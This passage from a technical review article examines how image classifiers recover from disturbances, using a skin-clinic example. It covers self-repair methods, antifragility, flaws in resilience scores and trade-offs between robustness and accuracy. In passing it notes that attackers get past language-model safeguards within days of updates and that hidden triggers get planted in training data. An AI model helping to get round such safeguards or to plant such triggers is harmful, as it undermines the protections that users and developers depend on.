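|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44% | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| Update with new data | 71% | 69% | 67% | 54% |
| Retrain on new data only | 70% | 69% | 67% | 50% |
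| H-LLM | 93% | 87% | 79% | 68% |

H-LLM did better because it removed the suspicious records before retraining. None of the other methods in this comparison cleaned the data. Deleting extreme values by a fixed rule and then retraining might have achieved much of the gain without a language model, so the table is better evidence for cleaning data than for using a language model to diagnose the problem.

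In the next experiment, the researchers multiplied some of the features in five public datasets by a constant. H-LLM detected the change and reversed it. With five features affected, its accuracy was 70% on the poker data, compared with 49% for the best rival, and 73% on the forest data, where the best rival reached 52%. On the airline data it led by only two percentage points. Real faults are rarely so easy to reverse, and H-LLM's diagnoses were less accurate when the researchers made the corruption less obvious.

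Testing before acting also makes false alarms less harmful. A conventional system retrains whenever its detector raises an alarm, even if nothing is wrong. H-LLM changes a model only if the change performs better than leaving the model alone, so its developers could use a more sensitive detector. Repairs chosen with the testing step were more accurate than those chosen without it, and a larger test sample led to better choices.

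The clinic would struggle to provide that sample, because testing requires correctly labelled data from after the change. With 50 labelled photographs, the margin of error on an accuracy of 90% is about eight percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a good repair from a slightly worse one. If the system tries ten repairs, the one that scores best may have done so by chance. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that success depends on finding the true cause, which may be difficult in complex settings.

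### Gaining from disturbance

All these methods aim to get performance back. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should come out of a disturbance stronger than before. They call this ambitious form of improvement "antifragility", a term from the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb. In their terms, a robust system performs steadily under known or limited disturbances, a resilient one only returns to its earlier state after a shock, and an antifragile one learns from the shock and can then handle a wider range of conditions.

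They give three reasons why passing a test before release isn't enough. The environment changes, developers never fully understand it, and a system that meets no new challenges can lose its ability to cope with them. The last reason doesn't apply to a fixed classifier, because its weights don't change.

The incomplete picture is the basis of their formal argument that rare disasters are unavoidable. They model a system that makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. The system chooses the plan $\pi^\dagger$ that looks best in its own model of the world, where some disasters seem less likely or less harmful than they are. The truly best plan is $\pi^*$. The cost of the mistake is the robustness gap:

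$$\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi^\dagger)$$

where $V$ is a plan's value in the real world. Suppose a delivery robot can use a main road or a shortcut across a river. The main road is really worth 80 points, and the robot's model puts it at 78. The model gives the shortcut 83 points because it ignores floods, but its real value is 43. The robot takes the shortcut, and the gap is 37 points. More practice inside the same model won't help, because floods never happen there.

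Jin and Lee adapt a theorem which states that, in any environment with at least three possible situations and two steps, some mistaken model leads to a disastrous plan. The theorem doesn't show that a particular system has such a model, so it doesn't prove that failure is "unavoidable". Jin and Lee rely on history for that claim, and the history supports it better than the theorem does. Researchers discovered a series of attacks that many experts had considered unlikely or impractical: small changes to images, physical attacks and hidden triggers planted in training data. Attackers also often find ways past a language model's safeguards within days of an update.

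### Does the argument apply to a plain classifier?

A companion theorem shows that the gap is always zero in problems with a single step. The clinic's classification task appears to be one of these, because the label given to one photograph has no effect on the next.

The formal model doesn't show that the classifier is safe from rare disasters. In the model, the system knows which situation it is in and can misjudge only how good or bad the results are. Even if it exaggerates or understates every reward, it still picks the best action in a single step as long as it ranks the rewards correctly. But a classifier usually fails because it doesn't know which situation it is in, such as whether it is looking at a mole or a melanoma.

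Underestimating a rare outcome can also lead a system to make a single bad decision. Suppose a lesion has a 3% chance of being a melanoma, and missing a melanoma is as bad as 100 unnecessary reviews. Sending the patient home is then, on average, as bad as three unnecessary reviews, so a review is the better choice. If the system estimates the chance at 0.1%, it will send the patient home. The formal model can represent this mistake only if the patient's later illness counts as a second step. Jin and Lee describe the model as a conceptual tool, and for a classifier the result depends on what one counts as part of the problem.

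The argument applies better when a classifier's answers influence what it sees next. A car that fails to detect an obstacle drives into a new situation, and people trying to get past a misuse filter change their messages after each refusal. A classifier that updates itself also faces a sequence of decisions, because each update affects its later answers. Self-repair can therefore turn a single-step problem into a sequential one, where a mistaken model can lead to disaster.

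### Who does the learning?

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average gap falls over time:

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta(t)$$

If three successive disturbances leave gaps of 30, 10 and 5 points, the average gap falls from 30 to 20 to 15. Nobody knows the best possible plan, so developers would have to compare the system with the best alternative they can build or simulate.

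The definition has two loops. In the fast loop, the system improves within its current model of the world. In the slow loop, the developers and researchers around it update that model when they discover a new danger. Engineers could run the slow loop by releasing a new, verified version after each discovery, which would suit supporters of a fixed classifier. Jin and Lee hope for a faster and possibly automatic process, but they admit that how to design antifragile methods is still an open problem.

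Scotti, Perez-Palacin and colleagues tried to automate the idea in *Antifragility via Online Learning and Monitoring*. They simulated a network of 14 wireless sensors and a program that managed the sensors' energy use. Like an immune system, the program kept a memory of past conditions. When it detected a change, it searched that memory for a close match. If it found one, it restored the settings that had worked then. Otherwise, it trained new ones.

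On average, this program used less energy than one that retrained every four hours and one that never retrained. It also spent less time training than the one that retrained every four hours. But a manager designed by human experts used less energy than all three, and the change detector sometimes missed a change. The clinic could use a similar memory by storing a tested set of weights for each camera. If an old camera came back into use, recovery would take minutes instead of 30 batches, and the classifier would still run only on weights that someone had checked.

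### Asking for the most useful labels

Active learning is a more practical way to improve a classifier. The classifier selects the inputs from which it would learn most, a person labels them, and the developers or the software then retrain it. The simplest version selects the inputs whose predictions have the highest entropy. Tent, by contrast, tries to reduce that uncertainty without human labels.

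The clinic's classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, so if a dermatologist labels 50 at random, about five will be errors. The 50 photographs with a confidence below 60% contain 24 errors, so labelling those instead finds almost five times as many mistakes for the same amount of work. If the clinic already sends rejected photographs to a dermatologist, it gets these labels at no extra cost.

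The classifier is wrong on 48% of the selected photographs but only 10% of all photographs, so the clinic can't estimate the classifier's accuracy from their labels alone. The method also never selects confident mistakes, such as the nine errors made with at least 99% confidence. After a change in diagnostic criteria, many of the affected lesions may be among these mistakes. A sensible plan would therefore include labelling some photographs chosen at random.

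Label delay remains a problem wherever a dermatologist's opinion can't replace a biopsy. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines active learning with test-time adaptation in models that link images with text.

### Experimenting on a system in use

Active learning deals with difficult cases only as they arrive. Jin and Lee want developers to seek them out through controlled exposure to rare events and safe stress tests, both before and during deployment. The obvious objection is that experimenting on a working system puts its users at risk. A hospital, for example, can't let its classifier fail on real patients in order to improve it.

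Jin and Lee reply that they want to keep the traditional safeguards and run experiments within them. Most tests should use simulations or isolated copies of the system, where failures harm nobody. When a live test is necessary, they recommend obtaining users' consent, having a fallback ready and starting with a small group. Near misses can also provide lessons without an accident.

This answers the concern about recklessness, but a simulation contains only the dangers its designers thought of or chose to generate at random. Jin and Lee worry most about events nobody has imagined, which are most likely to appear in real use.

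Starting with a small group also has a drawback. Suppose the clinic's current classifier misses 10% of melanomas and an updated version would miss 20%. If 2% of photographs show a melanoma, a trial with 500 photographs includes about ten, and the expected difference is one extra miss, which could easily be chance. To detect the difference reliably, the clinic would need to test each version on about 200 melanomas, which would take 10,000 photographs each. By then the new version would have missed about 40 melanomas instead of 20.

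The clinic could avoid those extra misses by running the new version silently on the same photographs and showing doctors only the old version's answers. It would still need the diagnoses to compare the two. A silent trial works here because the classifier's answers don't change the next photograph. It is less informative for a car or a misuse filter, where a different answer would have changed the car's position on the road or the attacker's next message.

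## Can one score measure resilience?

To choose between a fixed classifier, one with fallbacks and one that repairs itself, engineers need to compare how each performs after a disturbance. The resilience index gives each a single score, the area under its resilience curve divided by the area under normal performance. Moskalenko and colleagues describe eight other indicators, including response time, recovery time and the deepest drop in performance. A design may do better than another on some indicators and worse on others, in which case the engineer can't rank them without deciding which indicators matter more.

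A training program can also maximise a single number, and a hospital can write it into a contract, for instance as "at least 0.95 under a stated rate of memory faults". Moskalenko and colleagues describe a way to weigh it against ordinary performance, by choosing the design $g$ that gives the highest value of

$$w\,J(g) + (1-w)\,R(g)$$

Here $J$ is performance under normal conditions, $R$ is the resilience index and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose one design has a normal accuracy of 0.92 and an index of 0.90, and another has 0.90 and 0.96. The second scores higher with equal weights (0.93 to 0.91), but the first scores higher with $w = 0.8$ (0.916 to 0.912). Designers who use the formula have to state a weight, but the formula doesn't determine which weight is right.

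### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose the skin clinic tests two classifiers over ten periods of 1,000 photographs each. Both normally have an accuracy of 0.90. After a disturbance, classifier A falls to 0.60 for two periods and classifier B falls to 0.80 for six. Their scores are

$$R_A = \frac{8 \times 0.90 + 2 \times 0.60}{10 \times 0.90} = 0.933, \qquad R_B = \frac{4 \times 0.90 + 6 \times 0.80}{10 \times 0.90} = 0.933$$

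Each classifier gets 1,600 photographs wrong in total, so their equal scores are fair if every error does the same harm. But suppose doctors check the answers and can catch up to 300 errors per period. The system is unsafe whenever accuracy is below 0.70. A makes 400 errors in each of its two bad periods, and the doctors miss 200 in total. B never makes more than 200 in a period, so the doctors catch them all.

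Reporting the lowest accuracy along with the index would separate A from B, but not every pair. Suppose two more classifiers both fall to 0.60. One rises to 0.85 and stays there for three periods before returning to 0.90. The other rises to 0.75 for one period, then returns to 0.90. They have the same lowest accuracy and lose the same area under the accuracy curve, but the first takes four periods to regain 95% of normal accuracy (0.855) and the second takes two.

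Alves, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to area scores in *6G Resilience*, a white paper on the next generation of mobile networks. One remedy they describe is the cumulative resilience function, which tracks the system's state throughout the recovery and whose slope shows how fast the system is recovering at each moment. In the example, the first classifier regains 83% of its lost accuracy in one step and then stalls, while the second regains 50% and then the rest. Alves and colleagues also suggest replacing a single number, which they call "perhaps overly reductive", with a set of indicators such as survivability, time to recovery and the ability to detect problems. They add that there is no established way to measure how well a technical system learns from a disturbance, so even a set of indicators would leave out part of resilience.

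### Settings that change the score

The index also depends on choices the evaluator makes before the test. The table shows what happens to A and B when only one choice changes.

| Change | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Control period of 100 periods instead of 10 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Control period runs only from disturbance to recovery | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| Baseline of 0.85 instead of 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
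| Cost-weighted errors instead of accuracy | 0.963 | 0.845 |
| Rejected photographs left out | 0.990 | 0.933 |
| Time in days instead of batches | 0.741 | 0.981 |

The same failure gets a higher score over a longer control period, because the period includes more normal operation. The period's length depends on the expected time between disturbances, so a developer who expects fewer disturbances will report a higher score.

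The baseline matters most when classifiers differ in normal accuracy. If each one is compared with its own normal level, a classifier that stays at 0.75 throughout scores a perfect 1.00, although A and B have a higher average accuracy of 0.84. A classifier that spends three periods at 0.90, one at 0.60 and six at 0.95 also scores 1.00, because the later improvement offsets the failure.

For the cost-weighted row, suppose each period includes 20 melanomas, and missing one counts as much as 100 other errors. Both classifiers normally miss two. In its bad periods A misses four and B misses eight, because A's extra errors are mostly mix-ups between harmless growths. Performance is one minus the weighted error total as a share of the highest possible total. On that scale both still normally score 0.90, but A falls to 0.73 and B to 0.67, so B is now the worse classifier, although it looked safer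 by accuracy.

The next row assumes that A rejects 300 of the 400 photographs it fails to classify correctly in each bad period, while B rejects none. A classifies 600 of the remaining 700 correctly, an accuracy of 0.857. Leaving rejections out of the score is reasonable if a dermatologist can see 300 extra patients per period. If nobody can, those patients go without a diagnosis and the high score is misleading.

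For the last row, suppose the time axis counts batches of labelled photographs. Batches normally arrive once a day, but the two that A needs for its repair take two weeks each because the labels require biopsies. A is still used on patients during those 28 days, at 0.60. A count of batches leaves out the label delay, which may be the longest part of the recovery.

Two published resilience scores are comparable only if their settings match. Joint training added roughly 5% to the score in Moskalenko's 2023 experiment, and several of the changes listed in the table shift the score by more than that.

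### Where a disturbance begins and ends

To measure recovery time and the deepest drop, someone has to decide when each stage of the curve starts. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, point out that hand-drawn boundaries vary from one analyst to the next. They trained four kinds of machine-learning model to label each moment of a performance record as normal, disturbed or recovering. They used 457 simulations of wireless networks in which one to three of four base stations or access points failed, holding back 92 for testing. They then tried the models, without retraining, on 270 simulations of an airport in severe weather.

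One study calculated the resilience index from the start of the disturbance to full recovery, once with the true boundaries and once with the predicted ones. For LightGBM, one of the best models, the average error in the index was 0.9% on the networks and 9.6% on the airport. The error in the lost area was smaller, at 0.4% on the networks and 1.7% on the airport.

The airport's performance declined gradually, so the models detected the disturbance late. Late detection distorts the index more than it distorts the lost area. Suppose accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.89, 0.88 and then 0.60 for three periods. The index over those five periods is 0.79 and the lost area is 0.93. If the evaluator starts measuring two periods late, the index falls by 16% to 0.67, while the lost area falls by 3% to 0.90. A control period fixed in advance avoids this problem for the index, but not for recovery time.

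The models were also less reliable at recognising recovery. On the network data, LightGBM's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98% for the disturbed stage but 74% for the recovery stage. Every simulation contained a single disruption, after which performance returned to its old level. The method has therefore not been tested on systems that end up better than before, recover only partly or fail again.

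### The second drop

A classifier that adapts to a disturbance may fail again when the disturbance ends. In the doctoral dissertation *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) studied an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations, one object at a time. In simulated experiments, the disturbances were darkness and a filter that altered image contrast. With human help, the robot could learn to work under the new conditions. When the original conditions returned, its performance could fall again because it had partly forgotten them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Rimawi therefore counts the end of a disturbance as a second disturbance.

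Suppose a clinic borrows a different camera for the third to sixth of ten periods. An adaptive classifier's performance falls to 0.70 for one period, recovers to 0.90, then falls to 0.60 for two periods when the old camera comes back. A fixed classifier stays at 0.70 while the borrowed camera is in use and returns to 0.90 as soon as the old one is back. A test that ends before the old camera returns will miss the adaptive classifier's second drop.

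| Periods counted | Adaptive | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First six | 0.963 | 0.852 |
| All ten | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The adaptive classifier loses its entire advantage when the test also includes a return to the old camera. Any comparison of a self-repairing model with a fixed one should therefore include measurements taken after the disturbance is removed.

Rimawi's results also depend on the choice of performance measure. His curves show the share of recent objects that the robot classified without asking a human, which is coverage rather than accuracy. The robot acts alone when its confidence exceeds a threshold, so a robot that was confident but wrong would still get a perfect score. A second drop in this measure shows that the robot needed more help, but not how many mistakes it made.

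### Testing a sample of disturbances

A score from one disturbance says little about the next, because even two flipped bits can do very different amounts of damage. Moskalenko and colleagues recommend running many experiments and reporting the median and the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the results. That leaves out the worst quarter, which matters most for safety. They also propose a statistical test of how often the index is too low:

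1. The engineers choose a threshold for the index, say 0.90. They also choose an acceptable probability $\theta$ that a disturbance leaves the index at or below this threshold, a tolerance $\eta$, and a limit $\delta$ on the chance of a wrong verdict.
2. They draw a disturbance at random, run the classifier through it and calculate the index.
3. They repeat this $N$ times. The classifier passes if the share of low scores is at most $\theta + \eta/2$.

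The method comes from Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, who used it to test predictions under small changes to an image. The simplest version requires

$$N > \frac{12}{\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With $\theta$ and $\eta$ both at 5% and $\delta$ at 1%, this comes to 12 / 0.0025 × 4.605, or 22,105 disturbances. A classifier whose true probability of a low score is at most 5% then has at least a 99% chance of passing, and one whose true probability is above 10% has at least a 99% chance of failing. A classifier between 5% and 10% may pass or fail.

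The constant 12 is large because it covers every possible probability, including those near 100%. Shares close to zero vary less by chance, so a test designed to distinguish a low probability $\theta_1$ from a slightly higher one $\theta_2$ needs a smaller sample:

$$N = \frac{\left(\sqrt{3\theta_1}+\sqrt{2\theta_2}\right)^2}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For 5% and 10%, this gives 1,283 disturbances, and the classifier passes if no more than 93 of them produce a low score. When the tolerance is much narrower, Baluta and colleagues first run quicker tests that can catch clear passes and failures. In their example, the simplest version needs over 55 million samples to check a limit of 10% with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, but if the true probability is 30%, their method rejects the network after 4,246 samples.

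Testing resilience takes much longer per sample than testing a prediction. Baluta and colleagues run the network once on each altered image, but each value of the resilience index requires a full cycle of damage and recovery. If a cycle takes one minute, 1,283 cycles take about 21 hours and 22,105 take about 15 days.

The trials must also be independent, but a classifier that learns from one disturbance carries the effects into the next. Engineers can solve this by reloading the same saved copy before every trial. The result then applies only to the classifier's first disturbance after release, before it has adapted to any others.

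Statistical verification works for any condition that a trial either meets or fails, so it doesn't have to use the resilience index. With an index threshold of 0.90, classifier A would pass a trial in which its accuracy fell to 0.60. Without running more trials, the clinic could instead require that accuracy never fall below 0.70 and that it return to 95% of normal within a set number of days.

In *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026) rate each kind of damage from 0 (none) to 1 (complete failure). Their score is the share of all combinations of damage in which the system still meets every requirement. Their example is a production line with about 110 machines. To reduce testing, they assume that a system that copes with one combination also copes with every milder one. That may not hold for a self-repairing classifier, since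 mild damage might not trigger the repair.

This score would separate A from B if the requirements included the 0.70 floor, but it can still give the same score to classifiers with different weaknesses. One classifier might tolerate any camera change but only the milder half of memory faults, while another tolerates any memory fault but only the milder half of camera changes. Both would score 0.5, even though the clinic's choice between them should depend on which disturbance it expects.

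### What sampled disturbances cannot guarantee

The verdict holds only for the distribution the engineers drew the disturbances from. If they sample changes from five camera models, the 99% confidence doesn't extend to a sixth. A larger sample reduces the statistical error but doesn't make the simulated disturbances more realistic.

Attackers search for harmful alterations rather than choosing at random, so if 5% of possible alterations defeat the classifier, an attacker needs to find only one of them. Baluta and colleagues distinguish the share of harmful alterations around an image from the size of the smallest one. A classifier can have few harmful alterations and still have one very close to the original image. They found that the alteration size at which harmful examples stop being very rare correlates strongly with the size that known attacks need, though the correlation was only 0.39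 for one network and attack. Sampling can help compare models, but it can't replace testing with a strong attack or a proof of robustness.

Rare disasters are a further problem. To distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000 with the formula above, engineers would need about 640,000 disturbances. Alves and colleagues warn that ordinary random simulation may be inadequate for events this rare, and they call for specialised techniques.

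### What a report should contain

The resilience index is useful for tuning versions of one system under fixed settings. It isn't enough to decide whether a classifier is safe to use. A reader who wants to judge that needs at least the following:

- the type and size of the disturbances, and how the evaluators chose them
- the full curve, including the period after the disturbance ends
- normal accuracy, lowest accuracy and the time spent below a stated safety limit
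- the time to regain 95% of normal performance, in hours as well as batches, and the number of labels used
- coverage, with the error rate among the answered cases
- the index with its control period and baseline, and its worst results as well as its median

Publishing the curves would take little effort and would let others recalculate the index with their own settings. It would also let researchers test whether a single score is enough. They could collect curves from many classifiers in real use, along with records of the harm that followed, such as missed diagnoses or blocked ambulances, and check whether the index predicts that harm as well as the lowest accuracy and recovery time do. If it does, and the classifiers rank the same under any reasonable settings, one score is enough for that use. If the ranking changes with the control period or the weight given to errors, buyers should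 set separate limits on how far accuracy falls and how long recovery takes.

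## Do the four goals conflict?

A hospital that scores designs by $wJ + (1-w)R$, where $J$ is normal performance and $R$ is the resilience index, expects to trade some of one for more of the other. The earlier comparison had an accurate design ($J = 0.92$, $R = 0.90$) and a resilient one ($J = 0.90$, $R = 0.96$). An ideal design would combine the better score on each measure ($J = 0.92$, $R = 0.96$).

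| Weight $w$ on normal performance | Accurate | Resilient | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.910 | 0.930 | 0.940 |
| 0.75 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.930 |
| 0.9 | 0.918 | 0.906 | 0.924 |

The accurate and resilient designs tie when

$$w = \frac{R_2-R_1}{(J_1-J_2)+(R_2-R_1)} = \frac{0.06}{0.02+0.06} = 0.75$$

The accurate design is better above that weight, and the resilient one is better below it. The ideal design is best at every weight, so a hospital that could buy it would not have to give up some of one goal to get more of another. Two goals conflict only if such a design is impossible or nobody yet knows how to build it. A proof can show that it is impossible under stated assumptions, but measurements can only show that the models tested so far fall short.

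Moskalenko and colleagues conclude that methods exist for every part of resilience, but that engineers can't always combine them. The evidence is much stronger for some conflicts than for others.

### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

Robust training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Here is a simplified version of the theoretical argument. Suppose a lesion's outline gives the right diagnosis, mole or melanoma, in 90% of cases, and no permitted alteration changes the outline. Each photograph also yields 100 measurements of faint texture, which average +0.1 for melanomas and −0.1 for moles. Each measurement varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so its sign gives the right diagnosis in 97.7% of cases.

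Now let an attacker change every texture measurement by up to 0.2. A melanoma's texture can then look exactly like a mole's, and a classifier that relies on texture is right only 2.3% of the time. A cleverer classifier can't escape the problem. An altered melanoma with a typical outline looks the same as an unaltered mole with a misleading outline, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Misleading outlines are one ninth as common as typical ones. If moles and melanomas are equally common, it follows that

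$$\text{robust accuracy} \le 9 \times \text{ordinary error rate}$$

A classifier with 90% robust accuracy must therefore be wrong on at least 10% of ordinary photographs, however much data it learns from. But the conflict depends on the size of the attack. If the attacker can change each measurement by only 0.02, the texture classifier is still right in 94.5% of cases and beats the outline classifier on both ordinary and robust accuracy.

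We need measurements to tell whether real photographs resemble this example. Researchers have studied the question since at least 2019, when Raghunathan and colleagues published *Adversarial training can hurt generalization*, which *Robust Alignment* (2026) cites. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, matching 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives the differences in ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

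| Images and permitted alteration | Robust models | Mean gap to the same architecture with ordinary training | Mean gap between the ten most robust models and the best ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 20 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

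Comparing models with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but Bunzel could match the architecture exactly for only 90 of the models. Even these pairs may differ in training data and other settings. Approximate matches brought the number of models with a baseline to 184, and only two of these exceeded their baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

Robust models now lose less ordinary accuracy than they used to. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2023 averaged 93.2% ordinary accuracy, while the best ordinary model had already passed 99% in 2019. On ImageNet, the robust models of 2024 averaged 77.4%, against 91.0% for the best ordinary model. More training data and larger networks have helped, but they may not close the gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10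 rose with both and then levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people, and a classifier should not be expected to get those "right".

People recognise most of the altered photographs, which suggests that a classifier of everyday objects could be both accurate and robust. One partial solution is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS does this and has the highest ordinary accuracy of the 98 models in the first row, at 95.2%.

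Another is to train one network on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tests how much weight the unaltered images should get, much as $w$ sets the weight on $J$. On CIFAR-10, doubling that weight from its lowest setting raised a ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and also raised its accuracy at all four attack strengths. For WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, ordinary accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. Differences this small may be partly due to chance. Still, the smaller network had room to improve on both goals at once, so a poor training mixture can look like a conflict between them. Better mixtures reduce the ordinary accuracy lost in making a network robust, but nobody has yet eliminated that loss.

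### Attacks and memory faults

Moskalenko and colleagues report that adversarial training lowers a network's tolerance of faults. Their source is *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019), which mostly measures fault tolerance indirectly, by the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. The idea is that a network with a small gap spreads its work evenly over many weights, so it can lose a few without much harm. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

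| Training | Training images | New images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 86.2% | 9.3 points |
| With a penalty on large weights | 89.2% | 82.2% | 7.0 points |
| Adversarial, up to 2/255 | 90.1% | 81.9% | 8.2 points |
| Adversarial, up to 4/255 | 91.0% | 80.1% | 11.0 points |
| Adversarial, up to 8/255 | 93.3% | 76.0% | 17.2 points |

Strong adversarial training has a larger gap than ordinary training, but the mildest version has a smaller one. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, adversarial training widened the gap by less than one point. The gap is also a doubtful measure, since a classifier that guessed at random would have none.

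In one experiment, Duddu and colleagues simulated faults by setting randomly chosen weights to zero. As the share of zeroed weights rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.9 points of accuracy, while a network trained with the penalty on large weights lost 1.1. But the comparison included no ordinary network, so the penalty's benefit may account for much of the difference.

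In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) compared versions of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, trained with and without adversarial training. They set weights to zero in steps of 10%. The adversarially trained version started to fail earlier, and the gap in accuracy was clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero. Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training places the boundaries between classes so precisely that damage to the weights easily disrupts them.

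With 40% of its weights set to zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% over five runs, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points. It had also trained for 15 rounds instead of 10, so the attacks in its training may not explain the whole difference. The evidence therefore shows only a tendency toward conflict, measured in a few small networks with extreme damage.

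The conflict may also be avoidable. Dangarikar and Merkel cite an earlier study of simpler networks that found the same weakness and proposed an extra training term to improve performance when inputs and weights change together. Joint training might have a similar effect, but the published comparisons don't show whether it does. Engineers can also protect the weights separately with error-correcting memory and checksums, which work however the network was trained. The conflict therefore matters mainly where fault tolerance has to come from training.

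### Adapting without labels and resisting attacks

Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a classifier on labelled images from one setting and unlabelled images from another. The clinic could use it to prepare for a new camera before anyone has diagnosed the new photographs. But Lo and Patel (2022) point out in *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that adversarial training normally needs the correct label to find the most damaging alteration.

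The obvious substitute is to train the classifier to give the same answer before and after an alteration. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, explain why this can go wrong. Let $e$ be the error rate on the unaltered new images, $\tilde e$ the error rate on the altered ones and $d$ the share of images on which the two answers differ. Then

$$\tilde e + e \le d + 2e$$

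If the classifier is wrong on 15% of the unaltered photographs, and altering them changes its answer on 20%, it is wrong on at most 35% of the altered ones. Without labels, the training program can measure how often the answer changes but not how often it is wrong. A classifier that calls every lesion a mole never changes its answer, yet it misses every melanoma. Training for consistency can therefore pull correct answers towards wrong ones.

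Huang and colleagues saw this in tests of five adaptation methods on four datasets. Adding adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images and only slightly improved it on attacked ones. *Robustified Domain Adaptation* (2020) had already reported a severe drop and given a similar explanation. However, the inequality only sets an upper limit on the errors, so it doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable. A classifier that got every image right, altered or not, would make both terms zero.

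The remedy from Huang and colleagues is to separate the two kinds of training:

1. Adapt an ordinary classifier to the new images, then freeze it.
2. Train a second classifier to match the frozen one's answers, on altered images as well as unaltered ones.

Because the answers are frozen, the attacks no longer shift them towards the wrong class. Huang and colleagues report that this improved robustness on four datasets while preserving the benefits of adaptation. However, the second classifier inherits the first one's mistakes, so if the adapted classifier labels a melanoma as a mole, the second robustly gives the same wrong answer.

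There is also evidence that the two goals can help each other. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), networks that were adversarially trained before adaptation were more accurate on unaltered images than networks with ordinary pre-training. The conflict thus seems to come from training for both goals at once, and training in stages can relieve it. This casts some doubt on the view that engineers should optimise everything together.

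### Fast adaptation and old knowledge

Moskalenko and colleagues state that a large system can hardly both adapt quickly and avoid catastrophic forgetting, but they offer no measurements. One example is Rimawi's robot, which partly forgot its original conditions.

The conflict is easy to derive when old and new conditions need different values of the same setting. Suppose the clinic's software corrects brightness with one number and, after each batch, moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the value that suits the latest photographs. After $k$ batches from a new camera, the share of the old value that remains is

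$$(1-\alpha)^k$$

The software gets at least 95% of the way to the new value in five batches with $\alpha = 0.5$, and in 29 batches with $\alpha = 0.1$. But the fast version also loses the old camera's value in five batches, and three faulty batches move it 88% of the way to a wrong value, compared with 27% for the slow version.

This proves the conflict only when all cameras share one setting. The software could store a separate value for each camera, or freeze the original network and put the changes in adapters, as Moskalenko's meta-trained models do. Both options need more memory and require the software to recognise which camera took a photograph. Training on many disturbances may also help, but checking this requires testing the classifier again under the original conditions.

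Forgetting can also be the right response. When dermatologists revise their criteria for borderline lesions, the classifier should drop the old rule and keep the rest of what it has learned. A measure that rewards retaining everything would penalise this correct repair.

### Resisting an attacker and noticing one

Most security researchers try to make classifiers hard to fool. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) argue that doing so can make a successful attack harder to notice and to recover from. They study adversarial drift, the change in the data that results when attackers submit test inputs, learn what the classifier accepts and then change their behaviour.

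In a toy example, each input has two features. Legitimate inputs have the values (1, 1) and malicious ones (0, 0). A classifier that checks both features is harder to evade, but an attacker who probes it long enough learns to set both to 1. The attack is then identical to a legitimate input, and retraining on the same features can't separate them. If the classifier checks only the first feature, the attacker has an easier task but learns nothing about the second. Some attacks will then have the values (1, 0), and the defender can detect them by checking the second feature.

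Their system puts this idea into practice:

1. It ranks the features by how well each separates the two classes, then deals them out alternately to two models.
2. One model answers users. The other stays hidden, so attackers can't probe it.
3. The software tracks how often the models disagree. If the rate moves more than three standard deviations from normal, it requests labels.
4. If the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen, it retrains both models. It can keep the old division of features or make a new one.

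Sethi and Kantardzic simulated streams of 20,000 inputs in which the attack began halfway. The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream.

| Data | No response | Uncertainty monitor | Hidden model, old division kept | Hidden model, new division | Every label available at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Mouse movements (people or bots) | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
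| Phishing websites | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
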